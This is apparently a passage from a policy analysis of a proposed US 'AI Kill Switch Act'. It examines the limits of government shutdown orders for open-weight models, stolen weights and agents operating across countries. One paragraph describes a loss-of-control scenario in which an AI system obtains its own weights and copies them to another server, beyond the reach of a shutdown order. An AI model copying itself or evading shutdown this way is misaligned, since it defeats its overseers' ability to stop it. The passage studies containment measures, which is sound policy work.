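All these orders work only if the recipient can carry them out. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer can't shut off. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer AI through a hosted service "or other similar mechanism", which probably doesn't include downloadable weights. Rep. Ted Lieu argued for the bill in an August 2026 CNBC interview by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which companies keep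 on their own servers (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

DHS could try to cover open models later, because it would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the bill's definitions. But a wider definition wouldn't let the original developer control the copies other people run. A duty on whoever runs the agents makes more sense, although someone running copies to commit crimes would ignore it. If the coding company used an open model, it could still stop its own 10,000 agents through permits and credentials, and a law could require it to prove that it can.

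Two other measures might prevent or stop some of those copies. Blocking a release works only before publication, so the decision whether to release matters much more for an open model than for a hosted one. Expiring chip licences could eventually stop a large group of agents in a data centre, but not small models on ordinary laptops.

Stolen weights create the same problem for closed models. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights while pursuing an unintended goal. DHS could then order the vendor to shut the system down, but if the agent had already copied the weights to someone else's server, the order would stop only the original. Revoking credentials and blocking the copy's access to services would do more to contain the copy.

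An order may also stop agents abroad that the government has no authority over. Suppose a Norwegian hospital uses an American vendor's model. If the vendor can't separate its customers by country, a US order will stop the hospital's agents too. The hospital had no vote on the law and has no right to appeal under the bill, and Norwegian regulators may want the agents to keep working.

If ten governments could each halt a worldwide service, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of doing so by mistake or for political advantage, the yearly chance of at least one such halt would be about 40%. Requiring all ten to agree would make a needed stop nearly impossible. A more workable rule would limit each government's order to agents that operate in its territory and allow a wider stop only when several governments agree.

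Even that limit is hard to apply. A coding agent may run on a laptop in Oslo, use a model in Virginia and change a database in Frankfurt. An order from Norway could stop the laptop, one from the United States could stop the model, and one from Germany could close the database to the agent. The vendor and its customers would have to agree beforehand which country's order applies to each part, and have a way to finish or undo work when only one part stops.
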